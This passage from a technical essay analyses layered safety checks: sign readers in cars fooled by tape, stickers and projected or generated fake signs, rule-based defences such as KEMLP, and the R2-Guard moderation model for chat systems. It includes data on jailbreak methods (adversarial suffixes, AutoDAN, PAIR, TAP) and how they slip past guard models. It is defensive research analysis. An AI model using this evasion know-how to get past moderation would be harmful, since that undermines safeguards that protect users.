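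The damage is greater than the total suggests, because the car can notice a double error when the two wrong numbers differ, but copied errors always match. Suppose that unrelated errors match one time in five. If all errors were independent, the car would see two matching wrong limits on 10 signs. With copying, it sees them on about 109 signs, 100 from copied errors and about 9 from unrelated errors that match by chance. Copying a tenth of the camera's errors therefore makes undetectable errors about eleven times as common.

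### When the sources disagree

If camera and map errors are independent, the two disagree on 5,940 of the 100,000 signs. The camera is right and the map wrong on 4,950 of those, or five out of six. Always trusting the map in a conflict would stop the tape attack but raise the overall error rate from 1% to 5%. A source that is less accurate than the camera can still be good for detecting that something is wrong, as long as the car doesn't automatically use that source's reading.

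The car can instead use the lower of the two limits. If the Tesla had a stored limit of 35 and followed this rule, McAfee's tape would have had no effect. The rule resembles any-one-blocks, since a limit that is too high gets through only if both sources are too high. However, either source can slow the car by mistake. If the GPS places a car on a side street when it is really on the motorway next to it, the speed control might slow it to town speed in fast traffic. An attacker could also exploit the rule by making a sign's limit look lower than it is. According to Euro NCAP, overestimating a limit can be dangerous and underestimating it can frustrate drivers. This favours using the lower limit for a display or a warning, but the case is weaker if the system can brake.

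Another option is to show no limit. Tesla's older software did something similar when it was unsure of a limit, for instance because a long time had passed since the last sign. Tesla's *Speed Assist* explains that the car then dims the sign on the display and gives no speeding warnings. Pulling the cruise control lever also leaves the set speed unchanged if Speed Assist has no limit. Showing no limit would have prevented the acceleration in McAfee's test if the car had noticed a conflict. But the driver would also lose the speeding warning, often at roadworks, where the camera is right and the lower limit protects people on the road.

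The table compares these responses, using the same invented rates and assuming that half of each source's errors are too high and half too low. Each figure is a number of signs out of 100,000.

| Response to a disagreement | Too high, independent errors | Too high, a tenth copied | Too low, independent errors | No limit shown, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the camera | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
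| Use the map | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Use the lower limit | 13 | 61 | 2,988 | 0 |
| Show no limit | 5 | 54 | 5 | 5,940 |

Copying makes the last two responses several times worse at preventing a limit that is too high, though both still do far better than the camera alone. Showing the lower limit gives a wrong limit on about 3% of signs, almost always one that is too low, while blanking the display leaves the driver without a limit on about 6%.

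### The driver as fallback

The remaining response is to leave the matter to the driver, which carmakers do whatever else the software does. In its current manual, *Intelligent Speed Assist*, Tesla marks some limits as "assumed" and warns drivers not to rely on the feature to determine the limit. Kia makes the driver responsible for obeying the limit even if the display is wrong.

A driver has evidence that neither the camera nor the map uses, such as familiarity with the road and a sense that 85 mph is absurd on it. McAfee's researchers told The Register that a driver would probably notice the sudden acceleration and brake. Their own driver did, but he knew about the tape and was waiting for the car to speed up, so the test doesn't show how quickly an unsuspecting driver would react. It also doesn't show whether the tape would mislead people. Mobileye thought it would, while McAfee reports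 that many people who saw the sign did not notice the alteration. Neither cites a test with drivers on the road.

Heavy rain, low sun or a truck in front of the sign can make it hard for both the driver and the camera to see, and in those conditions the map is a more independent check than the driver. A driver who is used to a reliable display may also stop looking for signs, and then repeat the system's errors instead of catching them.

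False alarms weaken this fallback further. Van der Laan and colleagues warn that unnecessary or incorrect alerts will encourage drivers to switch the system off completely. In the current Tesla, drivers can mute the speeding chime for the rest of a drive but can't disable it permanently. A driver who mutes it after a false alarm on one road won't hear it on the next, even if the car has the right limit there and the driver is speeding.

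## Production sign readers that remember what they saw

McAfee's tape fooled one make of car, and sign readers differ between makes. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks on four production car models from leading brands in the United States. Almost all the attacks failed. One likely reason is that once a car detects a sign, it remembers the sign until it has passed the sign's location. This makes real signs harder to hide, but it also makes false signs easier to plant.

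### Thirty tests on four models

A hiding attack alters a sign so that the camera no longer detects it, although people can still read it. Wang and colleagues chose the three published hiding attacks that had already worked in the physical world on detectors they weren't designed on, because these had the best chance against a car whose software is secret. The researchers made the patterns with two openly available detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and tried them on stop signs and 25 mph signs. They counted an attack as failed if the car displayed the sign correctly.

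Of 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. For the rate to be that high, the other two combinations must have succeeded every time, so the attacks reliably defeated a sign-reading function in at least one car. Wang and colleagues note that some production systems can be much more vulnerable than the academic models.

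The overall rate therefore describes none of the cars well. It could suggest that any car misses an altered sign about one time in fifteen, when an attack on a given car worked either every time or never. Jia and colleagues published one of the three attacks in 2022 and reported that it worked on a commercial car, but that success did not carry over to the range of models tested here.

Variation between car makes protects traffic as a whole, because one altered sign is unlikely to fool every car that passes. It doesn't protect the driver of the vulnerable car, which has only one sign reader. That car would need sign readers from two makers to benefit, much as a developer can use language-model judges from two vendors.

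The tested systems represent at least 33% of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023, which is good coverage for a study of this kind. But the researchers tested only two types of sign, on sunny afternoons. They also kept the models anonymous by listing five candidates, including one they hadn't tested, so owners can't tell whether their car is the vulnerable one.

The low success rate is weak evidence about an adaptive attacker such as McAfee, because these attacks were developed against other detectors and reused unchanged. The rate is also only roughly comparable with 51.6%, because papers on such attacks usually measure success by the number of video frames in which a detector misses the sign, while the car tests measure it by whether the sign appears on the display.

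### A memory tied to a place

To test the memory, the researchers displayed a stop sign to a car for one second, hid it and waited 60 seconds. The car still had the sign's type and location in memory. They conclude that production systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has finished reacting to it, for example by driving past its position. They call this spatial memorization.

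Automated-driving software usually has a shorter memory as well, a tracker that links detections of the same object from frame to frame. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives typical settings. The tracker in Baidu's Apollo software starts following an object after four consecutive detections and drops it after six consecutive misses. The longest limit tested in the paper was 40 misses, or two seconds at 20 frames per second, so remembering a sign for a minute after it goes out of sight requires a different kind of memory.

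Remembering a sign makes sense in ordinary traffic. If a truck blocks the view just after the camera has read a stop sign, the car still has to stop. Without memory, the car would depend mostly on the last few frames before the sign, and the truck might block those.

Wang, Xie and colleagues inferred the memory without access to the software. A sign that stays on the display doesn't prove that the brakes or the speed control use the same record. The researchers write that the memory "might be" a major factor in why most of the attacks failed, but the patterns may not have worked on the cars' detectors at all.

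### Success at every moment, or at any moment

With this memory, the camera can store a sign after detecting it just once as the car approaches. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that plants a false sign has to succeed only once.

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p at each of n moments, and the moments are independent. Its chance of success over the whole approach is

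p^n for hiding a sign, and 1 − (1 − p)^n for planting a false one.

If an attack works at each of ten moments with probability p = 0.9, a hiding attack succeeds on 0.9^10, or about 35%, of approaches, because it must work every time. A false sign has to work only once, so its chance of failing is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

These formulas also apply to a stack of safeguards in which any one check can block. Each look at the road corresponds to a separate check, a hidden sign to a miss, and a false sign to a false alarm. Repeated attempts against a language-model agent help an attacker in the same way if one success is enough.

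The calculation depends heavily on the looks being independent, which they may not be, because they all come from the same camera and pass through the same detector. If the looks are perfectly correlated, an attack either succeeds at all ten or fails at all ten. Both kinds of attack then succeed on 90% of approaches, just as they would with a single look.

The table shows some cases in between, assuming that the first outcome repeats at every later moment on a share phi of approaches and that the moments are independent on the rest. Phi is then also the correlation between any two moments.

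| Correlation between moments (phi) | Hiding attack succeeds | False sign succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | almost 100% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 95% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |

Ten looks at phi = 0.5 reduce the hiding attack's success from 90% to 62%. This is useful, but it is only about half the reduction that independent looks would give. Correlation makes much less difference to an attacker planting a false sign, whose chances were already good with one look.

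A hiding attack's success rate over a whole approach can't exceed its lowest rate at any moment, while a false sign succeeds at least as often as it does at its best moment. Both limits hold regardless of how results at different moments are correlated, and even if the success rate varies along the road. Someone hiding a sign therefore needs a pattern that works from every relevant distance, while someone planting one needs a pattern that works from only one.

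A slower car gets more chances to detect a sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues divide the approach into stretches, each as long as the distance the car travels in the shortest time it needs to memorize a sign. If that time were 0.2 seconds, a car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover ten stretches in 40 metres, with one chance in each, and a car at half the speed would have twenty chances. If the chances were independent, halving the speed would cut the hiding attack's success rate from 35% to 12%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the ten extra chances come from positions between the original ones, where the image is nearly the same.

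### How separate repeated looks are

Research suggests that ordinary detection errors at nearby moments are far from independent. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, call such detections "highly correlated" because the chance of detecting an object depends mainly on persistent features of the object and its surroundings.

In one example, a laser-based detector loses a car for three time steps and then finds it again, probably because the car is far away and black surfaces absorb the laser light. Before the gap, the tracker puts the probability that the car exists at 99.9%. If it treats misses as independent, each with a 5% chance, three in a row are strong evidence that nothing is there, and its estimate falls to 11%, which would make it drop a real car. If it allows for misses that persist, the estimate falls only to 87.5%.

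Some causes of error do change between looks. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for automated driving, contrasts rain or snow with a reflective surface on an oncoming car. Errors in locating the car can count as independent if precipitation causes them, but not if the surface does, because it is still there at the next look. For a sign reader, a passing truck is more like the precipitation, and memory helps a great deal because the camera needs only one clear view before or after the truck blocks the sign. Low sun behind the sign is more like the reflective surface, so memory helps little if the glare lasts for the whole approach.

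A hiding pattern also stays on the sign, but its effect can change with distance. In outdoor recordings by Wang, Luo and colleagues, one published pattern hid a stop sign from YOLOv5 in at least 96% of frames taken from more than 30 metres away, but in none taken from 5 to 15 metres away. The closer view revealed the sign, and more frames from far away would not have helped the detector much. A second look is therefore worth more when the car has moved enough to change the image.

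### A detector's score and the car's behaviour

Researchers commonly score an attack by averaging its success over all video frames, which hides this dependence on distance. Wang, Xie and colleagues give an example in which an attack fails in every frame on a first stretch of road and succeeds in every frame on a second, for an average score of 50%. If the attack tries to hide a real sign, a car with a memory detects the sign on the first stretch and remembers it, so the attack's success rate against the whole system is 0%. If the attack plants a false sign, the car stores it on the second stretch, and the success rate is 100%.

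The proposed system-level metrics would replace the average. They measure an attack's success on each stretch, then count a hiding attack as successful only if it works at every moment the sign could be detected, and a false-sign attack as successful if it works at any one moment. Under these metrics, the success rate of hiding attacks designed with full knowledge of the detector falls from about 56% to 6.6% or less. Attacks transferred to an unfamiliar detector reach only about 13%.

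The new metrics can also change which attack looks harder. For a hiding attack and a false-sign attack from the same earlier paper, hiding is much harder against a car that remembers signs, but the usual score can rank the false sign as harder. Some design improvements that add more than 20 percentage points to the usual score add only about one point to the system-level score.

These metrics were calculated for attacks on known detectors, not measured on the four cars, and the result depends on how the moments are related.

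Wang, Luo and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 simulations of a car that had only a tracker's shorter memory. They recorded five combinations of hiding attack and detector outdoors, where the attacks hid the stop sign in about 45% of frames on average. They then fed the measured detection rates into a simulated car travelling at 25, 30 or 35 mph, and it never ran a stop sign. For one attack at 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames from 15 to 20 metres away, so the tracker registered the sign while the car could still stop.

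The simulation probably made hiding look somewhat harder than it is, because it removed detections at random within each range of distances. Apollo's tracker drops an object after six misses in a row. If an attack succeeds in 60% of frames, the chance that it succeeds in six particular consecutive frames is only 4.7% when the frames are independent, but 60% when they all share the same outcome. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) supports this concern. In its simulations of a car following another vehicle, the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall share of moments with a detection.

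A low violation rate for the old attacks also did not guarantee safety against better ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the distances that matter for stopping, and the violation rate rose from zero to about 70% on average. For one attack, the share of frames in which it hid the sign rose from 41% to 62%, while violations at 35 mph rose from 0% to 100%. The frame score had overstated the danger of the original attack, and it then greatly understated the improvement. However, the simulated car lacked the production models' longer memory, which might have stopped some of the redesigned attacks.

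### False signs and the price of memory

Ningfei Wang, the project's lead author, said in a UC Irvine release (2025) that the memory makes signs harder to hide but makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". The tests on the four cars covered hiding signs. Later tests by a group that included some of the same researchers provide direct evidence on false signs.

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make posters that sign readers mistake for real signs. Two production cars displayed the false sign, either a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning, in 97% of drives. After each drive, the researchers moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that a sign stored on one drive could not count as a success on the next.

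Another result shows how a frame score can understate an attack. At night, the group's false stop sign fooled a detector in only 47.8% of frames. Ma and colleagues argue that a car that stores detected signs would still accept it every time, since one detection would be enough. That inference is reasonable if the car's camera captures the sign in many frames, but they tested the production cars only in sunshine and with other signs.

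A single detection also doesn't always change how the car drives. In simulation, the new false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, but an older one never did, because the car recognized it only from about 15 metres away and had too little time to respond. Fooling a car with a false sign is still easier than hiding a real one, because the false sign can go unrecognized at most distances as long as the car recognizes it early enough to respond.

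Drivers may be more likely to notice these false signs than to notice McAfee's tape. Of 121 people who judged images, only 21% on average thought the new posters contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. But these people were answering a question about images, whereas a driver may not notice the false sign until the car brakes.

Car designers could require several detections before the car stores a sign. In a hypothetical example, one attacker hides a real sign 90% of the time, so the camera detects it the other 10%, and another plants a weak false sign that the camera also detects 10% of the time. The table gives each attacker's chance of success over ten independent moments.

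| Detections needed to store a sign | Real sign stays hidden | Car stores the false sign |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 35% | 65% |
| At least 3 | 93% | 7% |

The stricter rule nearly eliminates the false sign but lets the hiding attack succeed almost every time. Each row adds up to 100% because the camera detects the sign at one moment in ten in both cases. No rule based only on those detections can reduce one error without increasing the other. The memory in production cars is lenient, which helps when a truck blocks a stop sign but is harmful when the camera detects a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway.

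The designer can choose a different rule for each type of sign, according to which error would do more harm. To reduce both errors, the car needs evidence that the attacker's pattern doesn't affect. For example, the car could store a stop sign after one detection if a road map shows one there, and wait for more detections if it doesn't, although this would delay its response to new signs at roadworks. Letting the car delete a stored sign after it fails to detect the sign in several clear, close views would remove some false signs, but it would also help an attacker who can hide a real sign only at close range.

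## Specialist detectors joined by rules, from traffic signs to chat-model guardrails

A car with one camera can still run several checks on the same image, if each check looks at a different feature. Suppose someone projects a stop sign onto a brick wall. Its shape and colour are right, so a sign classifier may accept it, but it may be in an odd place, and the bricks may show through. Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, trained a model to recognise such projections from their context, surface and reflected light. A later version of *Phantom of the ADAS*, which tested projections on a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye system, adds depth and uses a committee of four small neural networks, one for each trait:

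- **Context.** Real signs usually stand on posts beside the road, while a projection can land on a tree or a house.
- **Surface.** A projection takes on the texture of whatever is behind it.
- **Light.** A real sign reflects the light that falls on it, while a projector adds light of its own.
- **Depth.** A real sign stands out from its background, while a projection lies flat on it.

An attacker who projects onto a smooth white board defeats the surface check but still has to pass the other three. *bAdvertisement* (2022) reports that commercial driver-assistance systems ignored both a sign's colour and its surroundings, so the context check uses evidence that those systems did not. *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms*, a patent text, describes the same four traits and a further network that learns how to combine the four results.

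The committee detected 99.4% of projections with no false alarms, but its true false alarm rate could still be above zero. If a test of 1,000 real signs produces no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, which would be a nuisance in a car that passes thousands of signs.

All four networks depend on one camera, so dirt on the lens can affect them all. How much the committee helps also depends on the attack. *bAdvertisement* hides false signs in printed advertisements on buses and billboards. Printed ink reflects light much as a real sign does, so the light check would probably contribute little, and detection would depend mostly on the context check. Researchers still use projections to test cars, as in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), where a projector casts false lane lines onto a test track.

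### Rules that connect a sign to its border

The committee learns how its four traits fit together. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, instead wrote the connections down as rules and let the system learn only how much weight to give them. Their system, KEMLP, works in five steps:

1. A main classifier assigns the image to one of twelve types of sign.
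2. A conventional segmentation program separates the sign from its background and its border from its content.
3. Eighteen auxiliary detectors each look for something narrower. Some receive only the border pixels and look for a particular shape and colour. Others receive only the outlines of the content and look for digits or arrows.
4. Rules connect the detectors' outputs to the types of sign.
5. A probabilistic model weighs the main classifier's output and the rules against each other, and picks the most probable type.

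Each type of sign has two rules. For a stop sign, the preventative rule is "if it is a stop sign, its border is an octagon". The permissive rule is the converse, "if the border is an octagon, it is a stop sign". Six of the twelve types have a unique border. The other six, including three speed limits, need a permissive rule about their content, such as "if the digits are 50, it is a 50 limit".

For each possible answer, the model adds up the weights of everything that fits it. In the simple case of "stop sign" or "not a stop sign",

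P(answer) ∝ exp(b + w × [answer matches the main classifier] + sum of the weights of the rules the answer satisfies),

where b is a starting bias for that answer, w is the main classifier's weight, and the square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose the main classifier has a weight of 2, each rule has a weight of 3, and the biases are equal. Stickers on a stop sign make the main classifier output "not a stop sign", but the border detectors still find an octagon. "Not a stop sign" gains 2 for matching the classifier but breaks the permissive rule, while "stop sign" gains 3 for satisfying that rule. Both answers satisfy the preventative rule, so it cancels out. The difference of 1 gives "stop sign" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, and KEMLP corrects the error.

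Suppose the classifier mistakes a rectangular sign for a stop sign. With no octagon, both answers satisfy the permissive rule, but "stop sign" breaks the preventative rule, so its probability falls to 27%. The permissive rule recovers stop signs that the classifier missed, and the preventative rule removes false ones.

The result depends heavily on the weights. If the main classifier's weight were 5, the stickered stop sign would have a probability of only 12%. Learning the weights from ordinary images would cause this problem, because the main classifier is almost perfect on them and would outweigh the other detectors. Gürel and colleagues therefore flipped its output at random in a share of the training examples, so that the model had to learn to use the other detectors. They tried eleven values for this share and reported the best results in their main comparisons, so those results are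 probably somewhat optimistic.

### Stickers on forty stop signs

Gürel and colleagues tested KEMLP against a physical attack by digitally adding stickers from an earlier study to 40 images of stop signs. The main classifier alone recognised 2 of the 40 altered signs (5%), while KEMLP recognised 35 (87.5%). Both recognised every unaltered sign. With so few images, KEMLP's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 95%. The test also left out changes in viewing angle and distance, which affect how well stickers work on a real road.

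A single classifier could do about as well if its training prepared it for this kind of attack. One trained on signs with small blocked-out rectangles recognised 90% of the stickered signs without any rules. But when a different attack could change every pixel by up to 8 of 256 brightness levels, it classified only 29% of the images correctly, while KEMLP with the ordinary classifier got 72%. The rules helped against many kinds of attack without special training for each, but they were less effective against larger changes. When pixels could change by up to 32 levels, KEMLP's accuracy was 26%, compared with 4% for the ordinary classifier.

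In these white-box tests, the attacker could see inside the model but targeted only the main classifier. The standard attack method calculates which small change to the image will do the most damage, and it can't do this through parts of KEMLP such as the segmentation program. The results therefore show that an attack on one component often leaves the others working, but not what happens when an attacker also targets the auxiliary detectors.

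Gürel and colleagues also trained a single network to imitate the whole of KEMLP, designed changes that fooled the imitation, and tested those changes on KEMLP itself. KEMLP classified 76% of images correctly at 8 levels and 37.5% at 32. Both accuracies are higher than when the attacker targeted the main classifier alone, so the imitation was probably a poor guide to KEMLP's weak points.

The segmentation program is a likely weak point because the border and content detectors both depend on it, which makes it what reliability engineers call a coupling mechanism. In the examples that Gürel and colleagues show, it still finds the border and content of altered signs, but the attacks used were not designed to disrupt it. An attacker who made it cut out the wrong part of the image could mislead all eighteen auxiliary detectors at once.

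The border rules would not have helped against McAfee's tape either. Signs for 35 and 85 have the same border, so KEMLP would have to rely on its only digit recogniser, which uses the outline of the digits. Tape that changes a 3 into something like an 8 changes that outline, so a road map would help far more.

### How much more detectors can add

Gürel and colleagues also give a formula for how KEMLP's accuracy grows with the number of auxiliary detectors. In the simplest case, there are n permissive and n preventative detectors, all equally good. The main classifier is right on every ordinary image and wrong on every attacked one, so it gets a weight of zero. Let a be the share of cases in which a detector gives its signal when it should, and e the share in which it gives the signal when it should not. For a permissive detector, the signal might be "octagon", and for a preventative one "no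 octagon". The formula puts KEMLP's accuracy at or above

1 − exp(−2n(a − e)²).

If a − e is 0.5, this guarantees 92% accuracy for n = 5 and 99% for n = 10. Together, mediocre detectors would be nearly perfect, even if the main classifier failed on every attacked image.

The exponent appears to be too large by a factor of two, because the proof counts n detectors although 2n contribute to the decision. Without that factor, the formula guarantees 71% for n = 5 and 92% for n = 10. The error can matter in practice. If a is 0.75 and e is 0.25, an exact calculation for n = 10 gives 98.6% when ties count as errors, slightly below the 99.3% that the published formula guarantees. Accuracy still approaches 100% as n grows, which is the main result.

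That conclusion depends on Gürel and colleagues' assumption that the detectors make independent errors once the true type of the sign and whether there is an attack are known. But some stop signs are still harder to recognise than others because they are blurred, faded or badly lit, and these will cause errors in several detectors at once, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs.

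The table compares three cases in which each detector has the same overall error rate, with a = 0.75 and e = 0.25. A coin toss decides ties. In the middle case, the segmentation program fails on 10% of images, which makes every detector wrong on those images, and the remaining errors are independent.

| Detectors of each type | Independent errors | Segmentation fails on 10% of images | Errors fully shared |
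|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 95% | 89% | 75% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 75% |

If the detectors are always right or wrong together, adding more of them doesn't help. With the segmentation fault, accuracy cannot exceed 90%, and an attacker would try to trigger that fault every time. The system Gürel and colleagues tested had only one permissive and one preventative rule for each sign, so its success depended more on the quality of the detectors than on their number.

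### The same reasoning applied to harmful text

Bo Li, one of the KEMLP researchers, worked with several colleagues over the next few years on methods for proving how robust such systems are. In *R2-Guard*, Kang and Li (2024) then applied a similar method to the prompts and answers of chat models. Their guard model has categories of harm in place of shapes and digits.

R2-Guard first gets a score between 0 and 1 for each category, such as self-harm or violence, and one for "unsafe" overall. It treats these scores as probabilities and then applies two kinds of rules. Direct rules connect a category to the final decision, such as "if it is self-harm, it is unsafe". Indirect rules connect categories to each other, such as "if it gives instructions for self-harm, it is self-harm".

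R2-Guard combines scores and rules by weighting every possible assignment of true or false to the categories and to "unsafe". An assignment's weight is its probability according to the scores, multiplied by e^w for each rule it satisfies, where w is the rule's weight. The final score is the share of the total weight that belongs to assignments in which "unsafe" is true.

Suppose a text scores 0.80 for self-harm and 0.48 for unsafe, just below a blocking threshold of 0.5. The only rule, "if self-harm, then unsafe", has a weight of 1, so combinations of the two labels that satisfy it count e (about 2.72) times as much as the one that violates it.

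| Self-harm | Unsafe | Probability from scores | Weight after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.384 | 1.044 |
| True | False | 0.416 | 0.416 |
| False | True | 0.096 | 0.261 |
| False | False | 0.104 | 0.283 |

The two rows where "unsafe" is true have 65% of the total weight, so the score rises from 0.48 to 0.65 and the guard model blocks the text. If the self-harm score were 0.05, the final score would be only 0.49. The rule makes the scores more consistent, but it can't detect harm if the category scores are low.

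With n categories and decisions, there are 2ⁿ combinations, so the calculation soon becomes slow as n grows. Kang and Li also built a faster version that groups related categories and works through one group at a time. It takes about 6% of the original's reasoning time and performs almost as well.

They can learn the weights of the rules without any real text. They generate random category scores, reject sets that contradict the rules between categories, and label a set unsafe if any score is above 0.5. Weights learned from this simulated data worked about as well as weights learned from real examples. This helps developers with little labelled data, but the simulated scores contain no information about which real texts several moderation models tend to miss together.

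### Three moderation models that read the same text

R2-Guard takes its scores from three existing moderation models: OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard and ToxicChat-T5. Their different developers and training data provide useful diversity, but all three receive the same text, so the rules combine three scores based on the same evidence. In KEMLP, the border and content detectors at least receive different parts of the image.

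To find out what the rules added, Kang and Li compared R2-Guard with an ensemble that takes the highest score from the same three models. They tested both on six sets of safe and unsafe texts using AUPRC, which summarises how well a model ranks unsafe texts above safe ones across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. R2-Guard averaged 0.869, the ensemble 0.816 and the best single model 0.776. Since R2-Guard and the ensemble use the same models, the difference between their scores is good evidence that the rules help.

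On the hardest set, which Kang and Li wrote themselves, Llama Guard alone scored 0.737 and the ensemble scored 0.653. The set pairs similar prompts, one safe and one unsafe, such as a question about a video game and the same question about a real village. The ensemble takes the highest of the three models' scores, so a false alarm from any of them counts. R2-Guard scored 0.758, so its rules more than made up for this loss, but they improved only slightly on the best of the three models.

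The results against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, look much more impressive, but the test contained only harmful prompts, so it couldn't measure false alarms. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, R2-Guard detected 98.7% of the prompts on average across five sets of requests with machine-generated suffixes and one set that a genetic algorithm had rewritten (AutoDAN). The ensemble detected 74.7%. Direct rules with positive weights can only raise the "unsafe" score, so they will catch more harmful prompts at that threshold and may also stop more harmless ones. The AUPRC results show that R2-Guard also ranks texts better, but they don't provide its false alarm rate at 0.5.

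R2-Guard did much worse against PAIR and TAP, two methods in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request based on the target's responses. It detected 58% of the PAIR prompts and about 37% of the TAP prompts. Kang and Li point out that rewriting can make a request less harmful, for example by changing a gun to a water gun, so R2-Guard may have been right not to flag some of these prompts. This is a fair objection to the benchmark, but measuring how many misses it explains would require new labels for the rewritten prompts.

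Kang and Li's figures also allow a rough estimate of how often the three moderation models fail together. The table's second column gives the product of their separate miss rates, which would be their joint miss rate if they failed independently. The third column gives the miss rate of the ensemble, which works much like a rule that blocks content if any one model flags it.

| Harmful prompts | Expected if independent | Ensemble misses | R2-Guard misses |
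|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| Suffix designed against Llama Guard | 22% | 31% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 8% | 20% | 5% |
| PAIR | 22% | 44% | 42% |
| TAP | 80% | 72% | 63% |

On plain requests, the ensemble misses about four times as many prompts as it would if the models' errors were independent, and on PAIR prompts about twice as many. This suggests that the models tend to miss many of the same prompts, even though they come from different developers. The estimate is rough because the ensemble uses scores for separate categories, while the individual miss rates come from each model's overall result. This mismatch is probably why the ensemble does better than expected on TAP.

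A suffix designed against Llama Guard raised that model's miss rate from 18% to 64%. It also raised ToxicChat-T5's from 46% to 72% and OpenAI's from 36% to 47%, so the attacker weakened all three models by working on only one.

The rules helped least on PAIR, where they reduced the ensemble's misses by only about 2 percentage points, compared with 31 points for the suffix. An odd suffix may lower some category scores while leaving others high enough for the rules to use. If a rewritten request reads as harmless throughout, all the scores may be too low for the rules to use. Kang and Li did not test this explanation, but it fits the way the method combines scores.

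### An octagon and a harm category

Traffic regulations fix the shape of a stop sign, so an engineer can rely on the rule "a stop sign is an octagon" to infer the shape from the sign or the sign from the shape. If KEMLP applies the rule wrongly, it has usually misdetected the shape. Putting stickers on a stop sign doesn't change the correct classification.

Reasonable people disagree about what belongs in a harm category, and whether a rule such as "if it is self-harm, it is unsafe" holds depends on the definition used. If "self-harm" means any text about the subject, the rule is often wrong, because it would block a counsellor's question or a person asking for help. If it means only text that encourages or assists self-harm, the rule is true almost by definition, but the moderation model's score must already separate such text from other mentions of the subject, and the rule can't check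 whether that was done correctly.

The rules in R2-Guard also run in only one direction, from a category to "unsafe". KEMLP's preventative rules can overturn a false stop-sign classification because every real stop sign has an octagonal border. A similar rule for text would need some feature that all unsafe texts share. The closest candidate is "if it is unsafe, it belongs to at least one category", which works only if the list of categories is complete. Otherwise, a text with a new kind of harm could match no category, and that would count as evidence that it is safe.

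When a policy changes, developers can add a category to R2-Guard without retraining the whole guard model. They supply a model that scores the new category and write rules that connect it to the others. R2-Guard adapted well when Kang and Li tested it by adding four categories one after another. But they acknowledge that people still have to write the categories and rules. A mistake in a rule affects every text the rule applies to.

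Some rules for language models are closer to checking that a stop sign is an octagon. Developers of agents, for example, write pattern rules that match a proposed action against a list of forbidden commands. Whether a command contains certain characters is a question of fact, but deciding whether it is dangerous may still need judgement.

### Two views of the road and one detector

More recent work on traffic signs has combined several views and moments instead of written rules. Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2026), in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, use two forward views, one with a field of view (FoV) of 50 degrees for medium distances and one of 25 degrees for long distances. Their stack has four steps:

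1. It reduces the number of colour levels and smooths the image, which removes some of the fine patterns that attackers add.
2. A detector processes each view, and the stack divides the detector's raw scores by 3 before it turns them into probabilities.
3. For each frame, the stack keeps the view in which the detector is more confident.
4. A vote across five to seven neighbouring frames decides the type of each sign or light, with more weight for sharp, high-contrast frames.

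The stack reduced the attack success rate from 37.4% to 18.2% on 100 one-second video sequences. "Attack" here includes rain, glare and dirt as well as deliberate changes to the image. The rate counts every sign or light that the detector misses or misclassifies, including errors it would have made without an attack.

The second step makes the probabilities less extreme and less sensitive to small changes in the image, so it's harder for an attacker to work out which changes to make. It can't correct a wrong reading in a single frame, because dividing all the scores by the same number leaves the highest score highest. In a preprint with the same title, Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2025) called this step "defensive distillation", a method that trains one network on the softened outputs of another. According to the journal version, the stack involves no such training.

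The third step chooses between the two views without requiring them to agree. If the detector assigns 60% confidence to the right sign in one view and 90% to a wrong sign in the other, the stack keeps the wrong sign. It also loses a useful warning, because disagreement between the views indicates that one of them is wrong. A car could respond by slowing down or checking a map.

The two views could fail together for several reasons. The same detector processes both, so a pattern that fools it in one view may fool it in the other. In 45 of the full dataset's 500 sequences, both views are sections of one camera's image. Two separate cameras on the same car still face the same weather, and Joshi and colleagues found that rain, fog and darkness together reduced detection quality by more than the sum of their separate effects. They left out lidar to concentrate on images. Their main quality measure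 averages the results for the two views, so it doesn't show how often both fail on the same sign.

Voting across frames is limited because every frame comes from the same camera. The vote covers about a fifth of a second, while the disturbances last two to five seconds, so it can correct only brief errors. Joshi and colleagues count the overlapping votes during such a disturbance as sevenfold redundancy, which would be reasonable only if the frames failed independently. The vote also adds a delay of 233 milliseconds, during which a car at 95 km/h travels about six metres.

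Joshi and colleagues tested attackers who knew about all the defences, which Gürel and colleagues did not do for KEMLP's auxiliary detectors. The stack cut these attackers' success rate from 42.1% to 26.4%, a 37% reduction, compared with 51% in the main test. Many of the errors that remained in the main test were serious. Of 548 failures, 89 involved reading a signal to stop as permission to go, and another 76 reading a red light as green.

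## Classifiers stacked around a deployed chat model

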